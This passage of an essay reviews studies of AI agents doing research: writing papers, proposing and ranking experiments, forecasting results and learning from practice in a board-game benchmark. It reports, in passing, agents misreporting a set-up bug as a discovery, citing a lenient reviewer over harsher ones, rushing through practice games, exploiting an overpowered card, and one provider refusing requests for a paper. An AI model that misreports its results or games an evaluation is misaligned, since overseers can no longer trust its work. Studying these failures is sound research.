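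A novice who knows the rules but can't rank them would behave in much the same way. The undergraduates who sorted mechanics problems by their objects had just taken a course on the laws, but did not see which features of a problem mattered most. Most students eventually learn which professors grade leniently, but the agents also seemed unable to rank their critics. The most lenient of their outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were much harsher, and both agents cited the lenient verdict as important in their final reports.

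The agents appeared to differ from beginners in how well they identified the limitations of their own work. Doctoral students in biology scored low on this skill and hardly improved in four years. Nguyen, who gave the agent's TabPFN paper the lowest possible grade, said it did "an excellent job" of stating its limitations and sometimes overstated them. Different people graded the students and the agent, by different standards, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds up, the agent's problem is that it doesn't act on faults it has already written down, whereas students often don't see the faults in their work.

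The agents may have failed to act for other reasons. They may have recognised the worst fault but had no better idea. They may also have continued because the assignment required a paper and did not allow them to report failure. The study's collaborators disagree, with some blaming poor creativity and others an inability to let go of an early belief. A simple experiment could help to separate these explanations by marking the one fatal objection in a review, telling the agent that no caveat will fix it, and seeing whether it starts again with something better. If it does, the agent had failed to rank the objections by severity, whereas an equally weak second attempt would mean that it lacked ideas.

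Training data may explain both. Trehan and Chopra recount that mathematicians who worked with an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, noticed a similar weakness in it, too much confidence in existing methods. This did not surprise the mathematicians, because published mathematics rarely explains why the obvious strategy fails. Uri Alon has similarly remarked that papers leave out the wandering between question and answer. The papers a model learns from include thousands of limitations sections from work that was published anyway, but far fewer accounts of abandoned work.

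It's also unclear how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the original authors thought were nowhere near acceptance.

### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to test a candidate properly, and had nearly 100 hours left when the money ran out. The result was again an underpowered study with no new contribution, although this agent found and used a dataset that had changed naturally. This verdict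 is Kirgis and colleagues' own, as they give no expert score for the paper.

The researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is close to the mistake it was supposed to prevent. More reasoning helped somewhat. Opus 4.8's literature reviews and writing were much worse in the pilots, when it ran without extended reasoning.

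There were only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, so they might have marked down an agent with a good but different idea. Africa added in a side note, which he said he wouldn't put in a review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This possible bias is a reason to treat the scores with care, but it can't explain the hand-picked data or the missing experiments, which the AI reviewer also criticised.

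The core team is also known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself, and says so in the paper. The scaffold bug reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The two papers had similar faults even though one agent was reset more often, so the resets were probably not the main cause.

Newer models have come out since these runs. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers, and Epoch AI has tried a related test on recent models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, even with thousands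 of dollars' worth of GPU time.

This project had a score, unlike the shadow evaluations, but the agents still had to find their own method. A score evidently isn't always enough for agents to succeed, although it was for the nine agents that recovered almost all of the performance gap in the weak-to-strong problem. Epoch also set a demanding standard by choosing a technique that worked. Many human attempts to invent a training technique presumably achieve 0% and are never published.

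### Epoch's tests of its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can do its staff's ordinary work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks, and AI failed at all of them. One task, given to Claude Opus 4.5, was to write an article about survey results. Ho gave the model about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. It fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided it would be easier to start from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance of managing such an article by the end of 2026.

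In the larger October test, which Mantell and Stewart describe, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The leaders met 65% of the criteria on average, but that doesn't mean they did 65% of the job, because some criteria are much easier than others. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In research design, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Similarly, the opening ideas were the best part of the work in the shadow evaluations.

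GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, which had its output limit set too low, failed in a different way. The TabPFN agent drew too strong a conclusion despite recognising the weaknesses in its evidence, whereas GPT-6 Astra apparently didn't recognise the problem and reported its effect as a discovery about the models. Supervisors teach students early on to check surprising results for faults in the set-up, partly because students also get excited about results that turn out to be bugs.

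No model met the employee standard in Hong's November test either, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

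That preference is a serious problem for deciding when to stop. A researcher who sees that a colleague's version is better has a reason to keep working, while a model that prefers its own draft will stop too early, however much time is left. A reviewer can be hard on a paper and still rank it above a better one, so the model may have this preference even though the shadow evaluations seem to be evidence against it. The AI reviewer in those evaluations never liked the agents' papers, but the agents stopped anyway.

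### No junior researchers took these tests

Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Epoch gave the same assignments to interns or doctoral students. The agents had to meet the standard of a leading conference or of professional employees, and most junior researchers would probably fail to meet it too. A second-year student who worked alone on the TabPFN problem for six days might have nothing to submit. The low scores therefore don't show how agents compare with junior researchers at running a project.

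How the agents failed is more informative than their scores, but neither has a human baseline, so any comparison with students is a guess. Students may also settle on the first method that seems to work, or answer a damaging review with caveats. They may be worse than agents at abandoning an idea, since someone who has spent six months on it has more to lose than an agent that has spent six hours. But few students whose paper had just been rejected would probably finish seven hours early with most of their budget unspent.

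The tests also left out the supervisor an intern would have. A supervisor who met with the personas agent on the first afternoon would have asked about the other two methods. Even the experienced scientists in Kevin Dunbar's study got such questions from their colleagues. Claude recovered from errors at least as serious as these when Matthew Schwartz was there to correct it. But Schwartz had picked a problem he knew he could solve, so he could tell Claude when it had gone wrong, which is much harder to do when nobody knows the answer.

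## Choosing which experiments to run before the results are known

AI companies seem to rely on agents far less for choosing research directions than for carrying out the research. METR studied how four frontier AI labs were using agents in February and March 2026 and, according to Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), saw no sign that any lab depended on agents for setting its research priorities or its budget. Agents might still be good at these tasks, and labs have released several stronger models since March.

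Choosing a direction involves at least three steps that researchers can measure separately: proposing experiments, forecasting their results and ranking them. An agent could be good at one and poor at another. For example, an agent that proposes five good experiments is less useful if it can't tell which to run first.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

Early evidence on generating ideas favoured the models. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to write one idea each for a project on prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them. Reviewers rated the system's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The researchers may not have offered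 their best work, as 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot. The system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

To see whether the ideas were any good, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 24 from the system and 19 from people. They spent about 100 hours on each project. New reviewers then scored the finished work:

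| Overall score (out of 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The system's ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| People's ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The difference in the final scores could be due to chance, but the scores of the system's ideas fell significantly more than those of people's ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Judging proposals is still a problem, because experienced reviewers had preferred the ideas whose scores later fell more.

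### Five experiments for each paper

In Kanke's study, agents attempted every proposed experiment, including the ones ranked last, so Kanke could compare each first choice with the alternatives.

Six models each read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, recent enough that there was little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, a model proposed five "minimum viable experiments", small tests of whether a direction deserves more investment. It did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead who chose the final five. One provider refused the requests for one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

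Each plan had to name a statistic and a threshold in advance. For example, one agent planned to test whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and set the threshold at a difference of five percentage points. Once the plans were final, the agent estimated the probability that each result would pass its threshold and ranked the five plans by how worthwhile it judged them. A separate agent, which saw neither the forecasts nor the ranking, then ran each experiment on a single GPU in at most 45 minutes. All but three experiments produced a result.

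Other models judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, which is a good yield for tests that cost a few dollars each. But many obvious next steps counted as new because the original paper was only weeks old. Kanke therefore also counted experiments that went beyond the paper with an idea that few researchers would be likely to list. Only 73 of the 194 met this standard, or 18% of all the experiments the agents proposed.

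About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. As another measure of obviousness, Kanke asked each model to list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the agents' proposals matched an item on these lists. One of the papers is about a faster way for a model to produce text, and its appendix contains an argument that the method is correct. The four larger models, working alone and in teams, made eight sets of proposals for this paper, and all eight began with the same check of that argument.

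The models differed a great deal in the kind of experiment they proposed:

| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 (alone / team) | Beyond the paper and not obvious | Total proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 / 3.3 | 42 | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 / 3.7 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 10 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 7 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 / 2.0 | 13 | 70 |
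| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 12 | 70 |

The two larger OpenAI models proposed two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. They also set stricter tests, and their results passed the threshold in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for the two Claude models. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, so a low pass rate isn't a sign of bad experiments.

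The model reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments, so it would be too simple to say that the OpenAI models have better taste. Someone might prefer Claude's proposals for checking a new paper carefully and GPT-6 Astra's for a less predictable idea.

The two smallest models had a different problem: their experiments could run as planned and still leave the question open. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but gave informative evidence only about half as often.

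### Whether unusual ideas are overlooked opportunities

An agent that departs from what other researchers are doing may have seen something they missed or may have a worse idea. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tried to find out which is more common. They gave six models, most of them small, the literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, collected over 90,000 research proposals from the models, and compared these proposals with the papers people published in 2026.

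People working in the same area seldom have matching ideas, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the human papers as the standard. The models' proposals overlapped with the human papers only 18% as much as those papers overlapped with one another. The proposals shared problems and motivations with the human papers much more often than methods or research plans. Epoch AI found the same weakness in larger models.

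Eleven reviewers then scored 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. These models' more unusual proposals, the ones that matched no human paper, averaged 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched one.

The comparison somewhat favours the human papers, because the researchers had already run their experiments and could drop whatever didn't work, while the models had to commit to a method in advance. Agreement with human ideas is also a poor measure of quality by itself. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched human ideas most often but got the lowest ratings from the reviewers.

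Systems that take research from idea to paper may be more cautious. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared ideas from these systems with ideas from other methods and reports that the systems' ideas were the most feasible. One such system, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also had the least original ideas.

### How well the agents forecast their own results

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave and what happened:

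Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the result passes its threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails, so lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

The agents averaged 0.192. Giving every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the results. The more interesting comparison is with a fresh copy of the same model that was given only the paper and the five plans. It couldn't search the literature or read the paper's code, and it wasn't given the agent's reasons for choosing these experiments.

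The agents beat their copies by 0.006 (95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse), so their reading, searching and planning did not measurably improve their forecasts. The average of the forecasts from copies of all six models scored 0.179, which was better than the agents' score. Averaging economists' forecasts similarly worked better than picking an eminent economist.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that models have steadily improved at a related task, predicting an experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments. The simplest method is to assume that the next score will equal the last one. Models have now closed about half the gap between that method's error and the smallest error that random variation allows.

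### Picking the best of five

The agents were less impressive at ranking experiments than at proposing them. After the experiments had run, three auditor models ranked each set of five by research value. The agent's first choice matched the auditors' in 38% of sets, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The study didn't show that the agent ranks experiments better than a very simple method, which is to take whichever experiment it wrote down first. The agent's top choice beat this method by only three percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better. The fresh copy's top choice did about as well as the agent's. A moderate advantage is still possible, since 83 sets are too few to rule one out.

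One reason is that the agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them. Their first choice was the experiment they had written first in 47% of sets, compared with 20% by chance. They also tended to write obvious experiments first. The first experiment was on one of the lists of obvious follow-ups in 61% of sets, compared with 35% for the fifth. Their first choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

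The first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for the last choices. Kanke concludes that the rankings favoured experiments that were likely to pass. At 47%, the first choices as a group were still far from certain to pass. The preference could otherwise be a weakness, because a test that is sure to pass provides no new information.

The agents also knew that all five experiments would run however they ranked them. They might think harder if the ranking decided how to spend a budget. Weak ranking matters little in this setting because proposing and running a single agent's five experiments costs about $15 on average, so a supervisor can run them all. It would matter much more if each experiment took three months.

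### More reading did not fix the problem

These comparisons suggest that missing information is not the main reason agents judge badly. The agent that designed an experiment had much more information than the fresh copy, but it did not make better forecasts or a better first choice.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation but doesn't rule out the rest. Each plan had to be detailed enough for a stranger to carry out, so it passed on much of what the agent had learned, as Kanke acknowledges. In the team sets, the lead who made the forecasts had no search tools either, and worked from the proposers' drafts and the critic's comments. Most importantly, the agents could find only public information, so a briefing from insiders might still help.

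Zhong and colleagues tried two other ways of giving agents more context. Some agents received a map of the field's most common tasks and methods, and others could read proposals from earlier rounds. The added context changed how widely the agents cited the literature, but hardly changed how well their ideas matched human research.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models examples of how experienced researchers had judged other proposals. The examples helped some models but not others. Models often relied on shortcuts in their written explanations, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

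Having models think more seems more promising than having them read more. The best model in Baig and colleagues' tests, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn made another model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, and its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although this wasn't statistically significant. Some of the models' weak judgment may therefore come from choosing too quickly.

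The agents in the rTaste study made their forecasts and rankings without seeing the results of any of their experiments, so the study doesn't test the effect of inexperience.

### Models as judges

Kanke's study had no human competitors or judges. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models that proposed experiments. To check the auditors, Kanke had another model plant one defect in each of ten copied experiments. A majority of the auditors caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms about the originals. They were fairly good at finding faults, but they agreed only moderately on research value, the judgment that determines whether an agent's first choice was good.

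Models may also share preferences that people don't. In Kanke's data, an agent's ranking agreed more with rankings by models from the same company than with rankings by other companies' models. If the auditors prefer the same kinds of experiments as the agents, they will judge the agents' choices more favorably than human experts would.

Baig and colleagues' study shows how far models' preferences can be from people's. They recruited ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, to score research proposals that a model had written. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the two. Other researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 managed 60%, and the other models did no better than chance. (Kanke's auditors had an easier job, since they could see the results.)

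The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though their guidelines told them not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. This fits the training-incentives explanation, because training usually rewards a model for answering the request it is given, while a good research proposal sometimes answers a better question than the one asked.

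The researchers had trouble too, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and before Baig and colleagues removed the doubtful cases. Several were early in their careers, so a typical junior researcher may not rank proposals much more reliably than a model does.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

On a fixed problem with a clear score, the best model now chooses experiments more efficiently than experts do. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight machine-learning problems to test this. To separate the choice of experiments from the programming, they had the model under test describe each experiment in words, while a second agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions. At least two experts tried each problem, and their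 best attempt became the standard for comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, which is equivalent to taking about 17 hours where an expert needs 40. The confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

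This is evidence against the claim that agents can't choose experiments. But these problems made choosing well unusually easy, since scoring typically took under ten minutes and the model could learn from each result before designing the next experiment. Kanke's agents had to choose before seeing any results. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and no expert tried this harder version.

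Experts were also better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. Most models tuned or combined existing methods, and the more successful attempts more often modified an existing method. The experts didn't invent any components either. Of their solutions, 72% combined published parts, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% modified a part. Few researchers invent a new component in a week, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish agents from people.

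Jaffe and Sherburn say plainly that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

### How a student's choices might compare

In Kanke's study, many proposals were workable, but few were surprising and the ranking was weak. This seems much like the work of a new doctoral student, who also often begins with the obvious next step from somebody else's paper. However, nobody has given students the same seven papers, so the comparison rests on impressions of what students do.

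The best direct comparison is still the study by Si and colleagues, in which most of the human idea writers were doctoral students. Their ideas seemed less novel than the model's, but the ratings of their ideas fell much less after someone carried them out. If that still held for current models, students would have a better sense than agents of what will work, even though beginners are usually thought to have ambitious but impractical ideas.

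A group of students would also probably propose more varied experiments than a group of agents, since even models from two different companies all started with the same experiment. A supervisor who wants ten different ideas may get them more easily from ten students than from ten runs of a model.

When a problem has a fast, reliable score, comparing AI agents with junior researchers understates the agents' ability. Opus 5.5 used less than half the computing that the best of several experienced researchers needed, which few interns could do.

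## What agents learn from experience while they work

An agent working on a scored problem can use each result to choose its next experiment. A junior researcher does this too, but also brings what they learned to their next project, which may be a year later and on another topic. An agent normally brings only what it or someone else has written down.

### Where a lesson goes

In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and then reported the cut-off runs as a finding about the models. A supervisor might notice this and explain the mistake to the agent.

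An explanation of a mistake stays in the agent's context for the rest of the session, along with the faulty runs and the code that caused them. The agent can use all of this without searching for it or having its weights updated. It can still fail to apply the correction, as Terence Tao found when o1 went back to an approach that had already failed.

When the context fills up, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary may keep a decision but lose the reason for it. If it records the new output limit but not why the supervisor raised it, the agent may lower the limit again to save money. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that their agents lost some of their instructions this way.

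Small losses add up over a long project. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving 20 of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The 95% is only an illustration, but a long task can easily involve 20 compactions.

An agent can keep a lesson by writing it in a file, which survives both compaction and the end of the session. But the agent still has to find the note later and recognize that it applies. Some scaffolds load a short notes file at the start of every session. Others search a larger collection, often by converting each note and the current task into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and retrieving the notes whose numbers are closest to the task's.

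This kind of search works best when the new problem resembles the old one on the surface. When a robot simulation stops early, the search may not find a note about output limits in a language test, although both cases call for checking whether the set-up caused the failure. The undergraduates who grouped physics problems by their inclined planes relied on surface features in a similar way.

The supervisor could also add a standing instruction to check for cut-off outputs before interpreting any failure. The agent would see it in every session without having to search for it. But instructions accumulate, and a rule that helps on one project can do harm on another. For example, an agent that must repeat every experiment five times will waste money on tests whose results never vary.

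A student who has presented a bug as a discovery will probably remember to check the set-up the next time they see a surprising result, even without consulting notes, though students can also forget or draw the wrong lesson. An agent with unchanged weights and no note of the mistake is as likely as before to repeat it.

### Patel's saxophone lesson

The best-known argument that this difference matters is Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to help with it, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models were passable, but they didn't get better with practice, and he had no good way to coach them. Patel thinks employees are valuable less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures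 and pick up small improvements as they work.

He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through notes passed from one student to the next. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without ever having touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

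Patel accepted that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad at first but became useful after he had rewritten several paragraphs. By the end of the session, the model had lost that understanding of his style. He had also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

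The saxophone example favours his argument because playing is a physical skill and the student starts with none of it. Some research skills are like that, as the builders of the TEA laser found. But much of an AI researcher's work consists of code, logs and papers, which the model has already practised with extensively in training, so a short note may be enough to help it avoid a particular mistake. Epoch has used a board game to test how much an agent can learn from notes.

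### Ten attempts at an unfamiliar game

In the board game Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the researchers wanted a game too obscure for models to have learned in training, but strategic enough that practice should help. Their benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has to discover what its 21 objectives are.

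Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current version of the benchmark, in which an agent plays the game ten times. The first eight games are for learning, and the agent's score is the better of the last two. It has the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a directory for notes. Its context fills up several times per game, so it keeps specific lessons only if they are in the notes or the summaries.

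The first results, in July 2026, supported Patel. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games and scored far below an expert who had reached 20 objectives. They managed "fatigue" badly, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and played about 7.7 rounds a day, not much better than the 5.3 rounds that random play achieves.

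The agents also explored very little. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst, but the agents kept building the same few types. Gemini 3.1 Pro even ended four of its learning games as fast as it could to get to the games that counted.

Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes were not the whole problem. Those models also had trouble acting on good advice. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.)

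A high score in the tenth game doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything, because it might have played just as well in the first. Epoch therefore started running each model under a second condition, with only two games and instructions to score as high as possible straight away:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games with no practice

A model's learning score is the number of objectives it completes after practice minus the number it completes without practice. At the time of an outside audit in July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

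In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Benjamin Ou identifies three of the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten games, with gains close to those of human players. This result came less than half a year after the finding that agents don't learn from practice at this game.

The human comparison comes from 13 people who completed the study in July and August for $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch compared each person's first two games with their last two. This may exaggerate how much people learned, since they knew their early games wouldn't count. If so, the models are even closer to people than they look. But some participants already knew the game and had less to learn.

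Epoch reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the best human player also used. This was one of the largest jumps in performance, but it may have had little to do with practice, since Astra might have noticed the card's power just by reading the cards. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets players skip much of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The ban makes sense for a test of gradual learning, but noticing something that makes the hard part unnecessary is also a large part of good research.

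Even without that card, the game is an easier place to learn than a laboratory. The rules stay the same, and the agent plays the same five days every time and gets a score at the end. This is close to the quick, clear feedback that people need to develop good intuitions. A research agent would have to apply what it learned on one project to another with different rules, and EBR-bench doesn't test that.

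### Longer contexts and better notes

One reply to Patel is that models may not need to learn as employees do if their context can hold a whole project, including every failed run and every comment from the supervisor. Compaction would then be unnecessary. Leading models can now take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

Epoch has some direct evidence on this. In August it ran five models with two settings, one that compacted the context at 250,000 tokens and one that waited until it was about 90% full:

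| Model | Change in score with the longer context (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.3 |

With the longer context, Fable 5 met two and a half more objectives, while GPT-5.5 met almost three fewer. A long context evidently helps only a model that can pick out what matters in it. Summaries may have helped the other models by removing old material.

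Keeping the original text of an agent's earlier work can still be better than using an elaborate memory system. Parth Asawa, Christopher Glaze and colleagues ran sequences of tasks, including software engineering and signal processing, with and without access to the agent's earlier experience. The difference shows what the agent gained from experience, much like Epoch's learning score. According to the summary in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), leaving the earlier work in the context beat dedicated memory products. The models the researchers tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are several releases old.

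Agents' notes have also improved. In July, the auditors of EBR-bench found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this on their own. Epoch has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more.

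ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept notes while playing another set of unfamiliar games. Astra chose which strategy notes to carry forward and invented a compact notation to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next.

These improvements fit Jakub Pachocki's point that reinforcement learning makes models better at learning from their context. But the improvements came from companies training new models, so Opus 4.8 did not become a better note-taker by playing Earthborne Rangers 30 times.

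More stored material can also make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* uses 802 tasks to test how agents perform as developers add tools, written skills and specialist helper agents to a scaffold. Agents sometimes failed at tasks they had solved before the additions, even though their weights had not changed. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% after developers added helper agents.

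Saving every lesson as a new skill is a problematic way to give an agent experience. Each skill may be useful by itself, but the agent has to choose among all of them. Human researchers can also have too many tools, but new equipment doesn't usually make them forget how to do a familiar experiment.

### Changing the weights during use

Another approach is to let the weights change while the model works. Test-time training turns the task at hand into training examples and uses them to adjust the weights, often only a small added set so that the original ones stay intact. A lesson learned this way would not have to be found again. It would affect whatever the agent did next, which is closer to how a student learns.

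Mistakes are harder to fix when an agent learns through training than when it keeps notes. A supervisor can read a bad note and delete it, but can't easily find a bad lesson in millions of adjusted numbers. New training can also overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues observed this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), where a model rewrote new text as training examples and then trained on them. The model got better at answering questions about a passage it could no longer see, but as the updates accumulated, it lost more of what it had learned from earlier ones.

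Training an agent's weights on its own experience also poses practical problems. A company that serves one model to millions of people would have to store different weights for different customers, and might have to repeat its safety tests as those weights changed. The agent would also need a way to separate correct lessons from wrong ones. If GPT-6 Astra had trained on its own account of the pilot experiment, it would have wrongly learned that the cut-off runs were a discovery.

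Patel didn't think reinforcement learning in its 2025 form would solve the problem. His video editors had improved by noticing things themselves, without anyone building a practice environment for each small part of their job. But he expected a solution eventually, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do in any white-collar work. He thought the effect would be enormous, because copies of a model doing different jobs could combine what they had learned, which interns can't do.

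### Who keeps the lessons of a project

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a September report on the development of an AI model for scientific and engineering work, has some evidence of where lessons end up when people and agents do research together. A board game can't show this, but the report covers a real project and analyses 769 task records from 56 participants. Of the 739 tasks with a clear answer about AI use, 96.5% involved AI.

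The participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task. Of the 588 tasks with a usable answer, human help resolved the difficulty in 76%, and the agent recovered alone in 23%. People rarely took over the work. In 35.2% of the tasks they added context or clarified what they wanted, and in 34.7% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method.

Clarifying a requirement gives the agent missing information, and an agent with better access to the project's files and discussions might need fewer clarifications. Diagnosing a failure is more like teaching a student, who should need the same diagnosis less often over time. *Atria Dawn* reports that later tasks needed comparable diagnoses again. The agent kept what it learned from a failure only for that session or in its notes, while the researcher remembered it the next time.

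The report concludes that lessons from trial and error still accumulate mainly in people. It argues that records and saved workflows help but leave the agent's basic research ability unchanged. It suggests that a breakthrough may require systems that absorb experience instead of retrieving it, perhaps through test-time training. Besides remembering what happened, a researcher has to recognise when an old lesson applies to a new problem.

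That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it only indirectly. The report doesn't include counts of how often the same diagnosis came up twice or how often a person repeated a mistake. People may also remember difficulties they solved themselves more clearly than those an agent handled quietly. And the project predates the models that now learn Earthborne Rangers almost as well as people do.

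How the participants divided the work probably also affected who learned from it. Agents often proposed methods, but people made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of decisions about goals. Those people could see the results weeks later, but by then the agent's session had usually ended. A student who suggested ideas but never heard which ones worked would also learn little about how to choose between them.

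A laboratory could change this by recording each decision, the reasons for it and the result, and giving the record to the agents on the next project. If those agents chose better than agents without the record, the laboratory could copy this experience to every agent and keep it after its researchers left. If the record did not change their choices, the case for changing the agents' weights would be much stronger.

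## Training research judgment into a model

A developer can train a model on a laboratory's record of decisions and results, as well as putting that record in an agent's context. Models have already learned to predict some research outcomes this way. The main difficulty is finding a score that rewards good judgment and is available soon enough to use in training.

### What training would reward

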